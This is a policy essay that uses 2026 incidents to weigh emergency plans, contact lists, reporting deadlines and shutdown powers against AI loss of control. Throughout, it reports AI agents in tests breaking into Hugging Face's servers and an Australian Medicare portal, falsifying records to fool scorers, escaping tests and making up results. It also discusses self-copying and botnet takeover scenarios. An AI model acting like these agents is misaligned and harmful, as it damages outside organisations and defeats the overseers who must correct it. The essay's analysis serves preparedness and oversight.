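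OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by accident that they were investigating the same event. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, and the companies made the connection when they compared notes.

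They had already been in contact three days earlier, however, on 17 July. OpenAI was then asking as a worried customer and did not suspect itself, so a telephone number would not have helped. An agreement about what the victim of an AI-run attack sends, and to whom, would have helped more. Hugging Face could have sent the technical traces of the attack to all the large AI developers, and each could have searched its own test logs for a match. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found the server name, but if it was by 17 July, such an exchange could have saved three days, and possibly more if it had begun when the attack was discovered.

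For a week after it cut off the agents, Hugging Face did not know whether it had been dealing with criminals, a state or a laboratory. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the answer came from OpenAI itself, five days after the disclosure. Neither company describes a government ordering any step of the containment. A government with sweeping emergency powers would have had no identified target that week, or might have used them on the wrong party. In Schneier on Security's view, the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. If so, the days spent identifying the attacker would have been dangerous in themselves.

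All these intervals warrant some caution. OpenAI measured its own response, and its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the quality of that response from their inquiry. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that both companies also revised their early accounts. The order of events is now well supported, but the explanations for the delays rest mostly on the companies' own statements.

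### The Medicare portal

In one case, OpenAI had to tell the Australian government about a break-in by one of its agents. The agent was researching medical spending. When it could not get the figures it was looking for, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate health statistics, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

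The break-in took place between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. Most accounts give the UTC date, 18 June. Nobody noticed it until OpenAI reviewed past test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began this review after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. That was 84 days after the break-in, counting from 18 June, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time.

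The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public about security flaws. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the matter nine days after the email. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, and its analysts were on duty the whole time the email sat unread, but they joined in only on the Monday night.

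The news of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 to send the email. The exact split is uncertain because OpenAI had recorded the case by 12 August but may have done so earlier. The government took the last nine days to pass the news to the Prime Minister's office. Attribution took almost no time because OpenAI found the break-in and its own agent had done it.

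A named contact who answered at any hour would have saved the 36 hours and probably most of the nine days, but would not have shortened the first 54 days. Such a contact might have shortened OpenAI's 29 days if the company delayed partly because it was unsure whom to tell, but the documents described by Information Age don't show why it waited.

The content of the message mattered as well. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", although it also explained that its model had used the flaw to read files and offered a briefing. Officials told reporters they had no clear understanding of what the agent had done until a technical briefing later in September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. A government can be notified on time and still know too little to decide how to respond. Plans that set contacts therefore also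 need to set the minimum information a notification must include, such as whether the system is still running and who can stop it.

The delay did not make the harm noticeably worse. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access or seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. If the agent had still been at large, OpenAI would presumably have telephoned someone. The 36 hours were therefore Australia's response time for a routine tip, and it could have moved faster in an emergency. But an emergency procedure starts only once somebody has recognised an emergency, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian security agencies noticed the break-in when it happened. The government has since set up a taskforce to review its procedures for AI incidents, and an inquiry will examine why its agencies missed this one.

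### Other breaches, and the ones nobody found

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). For the earliest breach, at least three months passed before the public heard. That interval includes detection, investigation and any decision to wait, and it's impossible to tell which took longest without more dates. It also doesn't show when the affected organisations found out, which matters more for containment than the date of the press coverage.

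OpenAI has said that the incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, so the problem is wider than one faulty server. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases involving the big developers' agents. In some cases the agents went against what their users wanted, and in others they escaped from tests or made up results.

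The known cases are a skewed sample. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because another incident made it search old records, and there may be others that no one has looked for. Because the public record leaves out events that are still undetected, it makes detection look faster than it is. But it also underrepresents events that were caught quickly, since an episode in which an engineer sees an agent misbehave and stops it within five minutes is unlikely to become news or prompt a technical report. These cases show that detection can take weeks, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how long it usually takes.

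### Where the time went

In the two well-documented cases, most of the lost time passed before anyone who could stop the agents knew there was something to stop. OpenAI received the alert that made it act eleven and a half days after the agents first connected to the internet on 8 July, and it began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. There were further delays in establishing whose agents had attacked Hugging Face and in telling the Australian government. The agents' ability to act every few seconds explains little of the lost time.

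The record partly supports premise 1. The agents took over Hugging Face's servers on a weekend, less than 13 hours after the first command, and a government without a plan would very likely have missed it. But the harm was modest and the company could repair most of it, so the case shows that a serious intrusion can happen faster than officials can respond, but not that irreversible harm on a national scale can.

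The record supports some parts of premise 2 much better than others. Better contacts could have brought OpenAI and Hugging Face together sooner, and would certainly have got the Medicare email to the right people. The rule on pausing runs addresses authority only within a company. These cases give very little support to fast executive powers for governments, since OpenAI stopped its own runs as soon as it understood the problem, and before that no minister would have known what to order. The premise largely leaves out detection. A plan made up of powers and contact lists would not have shortened the longest delays in either case unless it also required developers to watch their test runs and report what they saw.

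Executive powers may still be useful, but the 2026 cases don't show how much. In each case the developer cooperated, had legal control of the machines and could end the runs. Powers to compel would matter if a developer refused to stop a system or disputed that its system was responsible, or if copies were running on machines whose owners did not respond. None of this happened in the 2026 cases, so a government choosing what to settle first has better evidence for the contacts than for the powers.

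### Whether later systems would leave less time

An advocate of emergency powers can reply that these agents were unusually easy to deal with, and that more capable systems could leave far less time to respond. One of the outside investigators made a similar point in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describing the incident in the subtitle as "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

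The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this reply. The agents spent days on failed attempts and duplicated work, which a more capable system could skip. They weren't trying to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored. Many agents tried to falsify their own records to fool the automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the stated motive was to deceive humans. The agents' runs also ended when they reached a limit, and a system that wanted to survive would have had reasons to copy itself elsewhere before then.

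A more capable system would not necessarily cause a faster event, however. If it was good at avoiding detection, it might deliberately act slowly, keep its traffic looking ordinary and spend months gathering access. The first warning might then come only hours before the main harm, even though the event had been under way for months. Powers that can be used quickly could help in those hours, but better detection would help more because the warning would come earlier.

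These cases also don't establish a trend in tempo. The agents started slowly against Hugging Face, while on 19 July agents took control of a machine inside OpenAI within four hours of the first alert. One group of agents that day came from a different and possibly more capable model, but they regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, a head start unrelated to their ability. Measuring how capability changes tempo would require timing weaker and stronger models with the same target, starting access and defences, and the incidents of 2026 differ in all three.

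## The objection that nobody knows the tempo

A serious objection is that nobody knows how fast a real loss of control would unfold. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question, and there is no better evidence. Premise 1 is only that the harm may come before an unprepared government can respond. It leaves open how likely that is, so it gives officials little reason to prepare for an emergency that lasts hours rather than one that lasts fifteen years. A plan for the short emergency could be useless in the long one. Suppose a country's hospitals, tax offices and ministries had slowly come to depend on AI systems that nobody could direct any longer. Knowing which official may disconnect a data centre at three in the morning wouldn't help, because disconnecting it would itself be a disaster.

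Planners also know less about the speed of a loss of control than about the speed of most emergencies. Flood planners don't know when the next flood will come, but they have records of how fast rivers rise. No full loss of control has happened yet, so there are no records of how often such events take hours, weeks or years. Any probability that an advocate gives for the fast case is a guess, and a critic may ask why a government should spend money on it. Worse, ministers who had an emergency plan might neglect the slow case because they thought they had already dealt with loss of control.

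### How fast AI itself might advance

The best-known classification of speeds comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and covers the "takeoff", the transition from AI that reasons about as well as a person to AI that far surpasses humanity as a whole. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days.

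Bostrom thinks the value of early preparation depends on the speed of takeoff. During a slow takeoff, people would keep finding better solutions, which would make most earlier preparations obsolete. This supports the critic. In a moderate takeoff, people would have too little time to build new institutions or security systems, but they could use existing ones for the new problem. In a fast takeoff, someone might at best have time for one simple or pre-planned act, which Bostrom compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase".

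Bostrom admits that a transition this fast has no precedent, but still considers a slow takeoff improbable. He treats a system's rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. If an AI does more and more of the work of improving itself while resistance stays low, progress becomes explosive.

Researchers can now put rough numbers on this idea. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without more human researchers or more computing power. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help people find better algorithms. However, new improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms, *C* the capabilities of the AI, and *Ȧ* the pace at which algorithms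 improve. Progress accelerates by itself when

*ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1*

Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is well below 1 in traditional industries. The product is the extra effect of AI helping with the research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the condition holds if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9 per cent per point, so the feedback is about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be. It seems to be getting stronger, though, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The data behind these estimates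 are poor. Technical workers in one survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, while Anthropic reported a factor of about 4 for one of its models, and it is hard to know what such figures mean. There is no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

So a self-sustaining takeoff was probably not under way in September 2026. Even if one began, it wouldn't have to be fast in Bostrom's sense. Above the threshold, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve, but the rise could take years, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop it.

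The length of a takeoff also doesn't determine how fast an emergency unfolds. The Slammer worm spread in minutes without any intelligence, while a system that became very capable overnight might wait years before acting against anyone. Evidence for a slow takeoff would therefore be weak evidence that governments don't need a plan.

### Losing control gradually

Others expect no emergency, or at least none with a clear beginning. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to give them a say, and it would have much less reason to listen to them if it lived on taxes from AI profits. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most tasks, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to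 those that don't, and governments face similar pressure.

People could lose influence in this way without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying. They might not stop it even if they saw it coming, because companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in its favour. A booming economy might also hide the loss. People might eventually be unable to regain their influence, even though there was no particular day on which a minister should have declared an emergency.

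The slow scenario is as speculative as the fast one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A war or a long electricity shortage could interrupt that progress.

A third view combines the two speeds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that build up and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) with the three people who wrote its report on warning signs uses Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." If this is right, the event lasts years from the first disruption but perhaps only hours from the last one, and an emergency plan could help only in those final hours.

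The report proposes six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, to track the gradual part. At Level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems in use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern of them across several systems. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and corrections no longer work. One author says in the interview that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the process.

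Officials can use these levels without knowing an event's tempo, since the levels describe what people have already observed. But they can be hard to apply, because one event may show signs of more than one level. The attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it also measurably harmed an outside company, which is a mark of Level 4. The levels also have no set durations. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, but a system could move from Level 2 to Level 4 over a weekend or over three years.

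### Amodei's forecast

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that seems to give a much more definite answer. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

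Amodei's 6 to 12 months is the time until such a swarm might be possible, between March and September 2027, not how long the takeover would last. Headlines such as NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* could be read either way. Someone could accept Amodei's date and still not know whether officials would have twenty minutes or six weeks to respond.

Security experts disagreed about whether the forecast was realistic, and their reasons bear on the tempo. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected several of them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and a lot of computing power. Companies can monitor and cut off the use of commercial models, and anyone who uses a freely available model still has to pay for the computers.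 Lee called this "a clear leash". The need for computing power would slow a swarm down because the swarm would have to find suitable machines first, as Air and colleagues also noted about self-copying models. This limit is weaker for a swarm that steals its computing power.

Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. This could be much faster than breaking into machines one at a time, because a single corrupted update can reach thousands of customers. Other experts dismissed a takeover as far-fetched, or said that Amodei first needed to explain what "taking over" the internet would mean in practice. Estimating a tempo would require the same explanation, because the estimate depends on what counts as the main harm.

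The forecast is more useful as a deadline. If Amodei is right about the date, a government that takes eighteen months to write a plan will finish too late, whatever the tempo of the event. Amodei wants companies to slow down. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability. That delay would also give governments more time to prepare.

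### What a plan is worth when the tempo is unknown

These forecasts don't establish a probability. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* notes that no estimate of how soon an AI catastrophe might happen is widely accepted, and that there is no consensus on how likely one is. The newspaper cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous". The Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful policies, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

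One reply to the objection is that a government can decide whether to plan without knowing the tempo. It can work out what a plan would save in each of the three ranges and weight the savings by probability. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a loss-of-control event would do $100 billion of harm whatever its tempo.

| Tempo of the event | Probability | Share of harm a plan averts | Expected saving |
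|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast for any human decision | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast enough that a plan decides the outcome | 0.3 | 40 per cent | $12 billion |
| Slow enough to improvise | 0.5 | 5 per cent | $2.5 billion |
| All events | 1 | | $14.5 billion |

If the plan costs $20 million a year, it pays for itself once the yearly probability of an event exceeds about 0.14 per cent ($20 million divided by $14.5 billion), or one event in roughly 725 years. The calculation leaves out the cost of false activations.

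Most of the saving comes from the middle range, so the result depends on how probable that range is. In the next table, its probability is a tenth of what it was, and the probability removed is split between the other two ranges in different ways.

| Too fast | Middle | Slow | Expected saving per event | Yearly probability at which the plan pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $14.5 billion | 0.14 per cent |
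| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.77 | $5.05 billion | 0.40 per cent |
| 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.5 | $3.7 billion | 0.54 per cent |
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | $1.25 billion | 1.6 per cent |

In the last row, nearly every event is too fast for people to stop, so the plan needs a yearly probability more than ten times as high as in the first row.

A critic may doubt that an emergency plan would avert even 5 per cent of the harm in a slow event. If the plan averted none of it, the threshold in the first row would rise only slightly, to 0.17 per cent. In the second row it would rise from 0.40 to 1.7 per cent, because the plan's benefit would then come entirely from an unlikely middle range.

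The plan might also make slow events worse by giving ministers false comfort. With the probabilities in the first row, it would have to make slow events 24 per cent worse to cancel the $12 billion it saves in the middle range. A cheap contact list is unlikely to do this much damage, but a large programme that took staff and attention away from everything else might.

The size of the harm could also depend on the tempo. If events in the middle range caused only $10 billion of harm while slow ones caused $100 billion, the expected saving would fall to $3.7 billion and the threshold would be 0.54 per cent again.

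The probabilities in these tables are still guesses, so it may be more useful to ask what someone must believe to reject the plan. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of an event is 1 per cent, and that the plan would do nothing in slow events, should reject it only if they think the chance of an event falling in the middle range is below 5 per cent. They would need to know a lot about the tempo to be 95 per cent sure that an event would fall outside that range, but the critic argues that nobody knows the tempo.

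The critic would be more consistent if they questioned the yearly probability. Someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should reject the plan even with the figures in the first table, since it would save $1.45 million a year and cost $20 million. The expected-value reply can't prove this person wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology holds that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Few would dispute that if the 5 per cent were right, but no measurement supports it.

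The plan's cost matters just as much. At $2 billion a year, which might pay for special equipment and permanent staff, the threshold in the first row is about 14 per cent a year. Not knowing the tempo is therefore a weak argument against deciding who has authority and whom to contact, but a much better one against expensive preparations that are useful only at one speed.

A government can also reduce part of its uncertainty without learning anything about AI, by holding an exercise to estimate how long it would take to respond if it had to improvise. That response time sets the upper limit of the middle range.

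### The claim that there will be no time

Advocates sometimes go beyond premise 1 and claim that there will be no time to respond. The objection works against this stronger claim, because nobody can know that there will be no time when credible tempos range from minutes to decades.

A more careful version appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The essay argues that rapid AI progress would force the world to handle great challenges much faster than its institutions are built for, with no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". Its examples include laws on the rights of digital beings and rules for dividing up resources in space. A parliament could have two years for such a question and still lack time for extended deliberation, so this argument, like the one from AI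 Impacts, concerns years rather than hours.

### Trends and scheduled reviews

The critic is right that an emergency plan does little about gradual loss of control, because its trigger depends on something happening on a particular day. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI reduced this share by one percentage point a year, it would be 40 per cent after twenty years. That would be a huge change in who has economic power, but it would never set off a trigger that required a five-point fall in a single year.

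A trigger based on the trend would work better. A law could require the government to report to parliament once the share had fallen five points below its level in a base year, which in this example would happen in the fifth year. The base year has to stay fixed because, if each review compared the figure only with the previous year's, officials would see twenty small changes and might never treat any of them as important. The reviews also need fixed dates, because in a slow process there is always something more urgent to deal with.

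Tracking the tempo would take more than one measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie and how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace people. Early reviewers would therefore have to set provisional thresholds and correct them later. They might also come to rely on AI to understand what they were reviewing, so a government would have to protect their independence from the start.

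The warning signs for the two kinds of event differ as well. The Singapore Consensus recommends tracking whether AI systems gain abilities that could precede a loss of control, such as copying themselves without help and resisting shutdown. If these abilities grew, the faster ranges in the calculation above would deserve more weight. But they could all stay flat during gradual disempowerment, in which each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Most of the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators, such as scheming and deception, would miss it for the same reason.

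The remedies are different too. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing the income that AI generates. These measures need legislation, and they need cooperation between countries because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. An official with emergency powers could not introduce a tax system overnight, and would have no reason to, since the problem would have been building for years.

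If loss of control came gradually and then suddenly, a country would need both the regular reviews and the emergency plan. The reviews would also help keep the plan usable. Reviewers might find, for example, that a hospital could no longer run without the system that someone would have to switch off under the plan.

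## Settling authorities and contacts in advance

A developer might call a government on a Sunday morning to report that one of the developer's AI systems is copying itself onto other companies' machines. The official who answers may not know whether the government can order those companies to disconnect, or which minister would have to sign the order. According to premise 3, officials can settle such matters without knowing the details of the event. This is plausible for a contact list but less so for a power to shut systems down, because the right extent of that power depends partly on what the system is doing and who relies on it.

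### The questions that cost time

Without a plan, the government would have to answer these questions while the system spread:

- Who can declare an emergency? If only the cabinet can, someone has to assemble it first.
- Who may order a developer or a data centre to stop a system? Different laws may apply to each, and the data centre may be renting its machines to a customer it knows little about.
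- On what evidence? A minister may want proof when the engineers have only a suspicious log.
- For how long? A company's lawyers are more likely to fight an open-ended order than one that expires in two days.
- Who acts if nobody can reach the person in charge?
- Who is on call at each developer, agency and foreign government?

Some of these questions take minutes to answer and others could take days. A delay in answering one can also delay others. Nobody can request an order until they know who has the authority to give it, and an official who is unsure whether they have that authority will probably want more evidence before acting.

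The easiest question to settle in advance is who acts when an official is absent. If an official answers the telephone within ten minutes nine times out of ten, a plan that names only that official fails one time in ten. Adding two equally reliable deputies with the same authority reduces this to one time in a thousand, with at most half an hour of calls. The real failure rate would be higher, because all three might be at the same conference or the event might have disrupted the telephone network. Planners can reduce these risks at very little cost by choosing deputies in different cities and giving them a second way to communicate, and they don't need to know how an AI system might escape to do so.

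### Contacts at home

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early American proposal by Akash Wasil and his co-authors, describes a hypothetical company whose newest model speeds up its AI research about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety teams fear that it may soon break out and copy itself to another data centre. Some employees are worried about national security, but they don't know whom to contact or when officials would take them seriously. The government never receives a warning, although employees see the danger before the system escapes.

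Wasil and his co-authors propose at least one hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. They also want officials to interview developers' employees regularly, and auditors to work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The interviews and auditors would help with detection, which was the longest delay in the incidents of 2026, whereas a hotline helps only when someone calls it. For what happens after a call, they recommend an AI emergency unit to alert national security advisers and a clearer division of responsibilities between departments.

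They also recommend regular drills, which matter more for a contact list than for most parts of a plan. If a fifth of the people on the list change jobs each year, 36 per cent of the names will be wrong after two years. If someone rings every number each quarter and corrects the list, the share of wrong names never rises much above 5 per cent.

More than a year later, authority was still unsettled. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) concludes that the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, leaves open questions about implementation and authorities. CNAS recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the federal government's lead on AI risks across all agencies, and creating a working group on AI and national security led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council.

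Both ideas are sensible, since CAISI would have the technical expertise and the Council has access to the president. But an agency could reasonably call either one that Sunday morning, so a plan has to specify which one to call first and who decides if they disagree. Making CAISI the lead also wouldn't by itself give it the power to stop anything. More modest recommendations may be more useful for establishing contacts. CNAS wants AI companies to help update the federal cyber defence agency's incident playbooks and to practise with officials in regular exercises, which would help the people involved get to know one another.

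### Reporting deadlines

Some laws already require developers to contact a government after an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares China's rules with those of the European Union and two American states. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a stricter duty for the United States, modeled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

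| Rule | Status | Time allowed for the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms |
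| Ortega's proposal | Not law | Immediately, and never later than 24 hours after discovery |

All these limits are longer than the 12 hours that the unprepared government in the earlier invented example needed for its entire response. A developer could comply with any of them and still report after the main harm had become irreversible. The deadlines suit an event that lasts weeks, or an inquiry into one that is over. A developer can report sooner, but one that is busy with an emergency and worried about being sued may well use the time that the law allows. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which reduces one reason for waiting.

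The conditions for the shorter deadlines are also a problem. The EU's two-day limit applies to disruption that is already irreversible, so the report comes too late to help prevent it. California's 24-hour limit is better because it covers harm that is about to happen. But a system is easiest to stop when it has just begun to copy itself, and at that point it may not yet threaten anyone's life. In that case, its developer would have 15 days to report it, if the law required a report at all.

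Ortega deals with this by changing what counts as an incident. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not endanger national security. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would then be an incident. The developer would have to report near misses, and nobody would need to list in advance every way things could go wrong. This is good evidence for premise 3, because the trigger is clearly defined without anyone knowing what the event will be.

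The definition could also produce a very large number of reports, since many small surprises weaken a claim slightly. Ortega's regime covers only systems released to the public, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use as well, and after the summer of 2026 that looks like the more urgent part of the proposal.

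A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can shorten the wait between discovery and the report, though it doesn't speed up discovery itself. If a 72-hour limit had run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in, the report would have been due 26 days before the company emailed Australia. But under the American laws a developer reports to a state government, so Australia would still have depended on someone in California or New York to pass the report on.

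A law could require developers to telephone officials within an hour or two of a confirmed alarm with the few facts officials need first, and to send a full report days later. That seems achievable, since OpenAI now aims to notify its own staff of a serious flag within 30 minutes.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

Governments also need to warn one another, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for doing so. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council described one for "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed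 to use that name. The difference in wording matters only if the two terms cover different events.

A channel like this could prevent harm even if it did nothing to stop the AI system. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how the US or China would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into its sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A prompt call explaining that a test had gone wrong, and how to block the agents, might prevent retaliation.

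However, the caller can pass on only what they know. For a week after Hugging Face cut off the agents, OpenAI did not realise they were its own. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Beijing had called during that week, Washington could not have said whose agents they were. It might have denied American involvement in good faith, and Beijing would have had less reason to believe the next denial. So each government also needs a contact at every large developer in its country, and a rule requiring those developers to search their logs on request. Governments can arrange both long before anyone knows which company's system will be involved.

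By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the channel was working. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, citing a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A few days later, The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi Jinping to try to bring the idea "closer to fruition" at their next meeting. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

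Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement sets out a principle but doesn't specify whom a duty officer should call.

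By then, eight weeks had passed since the September announcement, with both leaders in favour and no emergency to distract them. This supports premise 2 a little, because it suggests that setting up a hotline takes more than exchanging numbers. In a crisis the two governments would hurry, and they could also use their embassies, so the eight weeks are a poor estimate of how long they would need. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. If they used the line for minor incidents, each would learn how the other words a warning, and would notice if nobody answered. But each report would also tell a rival something about a company's models or a victim's defences, which may discourage the two governments from using the line.

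### Powers to stop a system

A duty to report gets information to the government but doesn't give anyone there the authority to act on it. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, writes that "reporting is not response". It points out that California, New York and the EU all require incident reports, while no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. An official in Sacramento could receive a complete report within an hour and still have no procedure for using it.

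The Future Society also says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. This limits what any new power could achieve, because an order to disconnect a system is useless until someone knows which building to send it to. A cooperative developer can say where its own system is running. For stolen or self-copied systems, the government would need its own records of large data centres and a contact at each. Officials could compile these without knowing anything about the event.

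According to TIME, a September 2025 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that the British government lacks the emergency powers to deal with a disaster caused with the help of AI. The report called for powers to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to AI models in an emergency. Its examples of major incidents, as listed by Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, include the disruption of critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors. The Centre then addressed loss of control in a February 2026 report on how the UK government can govern that risk.

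A power to demand information is useful in either kind of emergency, so Parliament could grant it without predicting which will come. A power to restrict public access to a model is useful in fewer cases. It would stop criminals who were misusing a commercial model, but would do nothing about a system that had escaped from an internal test or was already running on someone else's computers. To prepare for those cases, a government also needs a power over the computers the system runs on.

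Governments can sometimes act quickly without this preparation. A British parliamentarian quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* claimed in June 2026 that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make two of its models, Mythos and Fable, unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen. If the claim is right, it counts somewhat against premise 2. But the company had those 90 minutes to comply, and officials may have spent weeks deciding. They also knew whom to order, and Anthropic controlled the access they wanted cut. The parliamentarian was worried that British public services increasingly depend on American AI companies. A government needs to be able to warn other countries before it turns off a system they use, so its contact list should include them.

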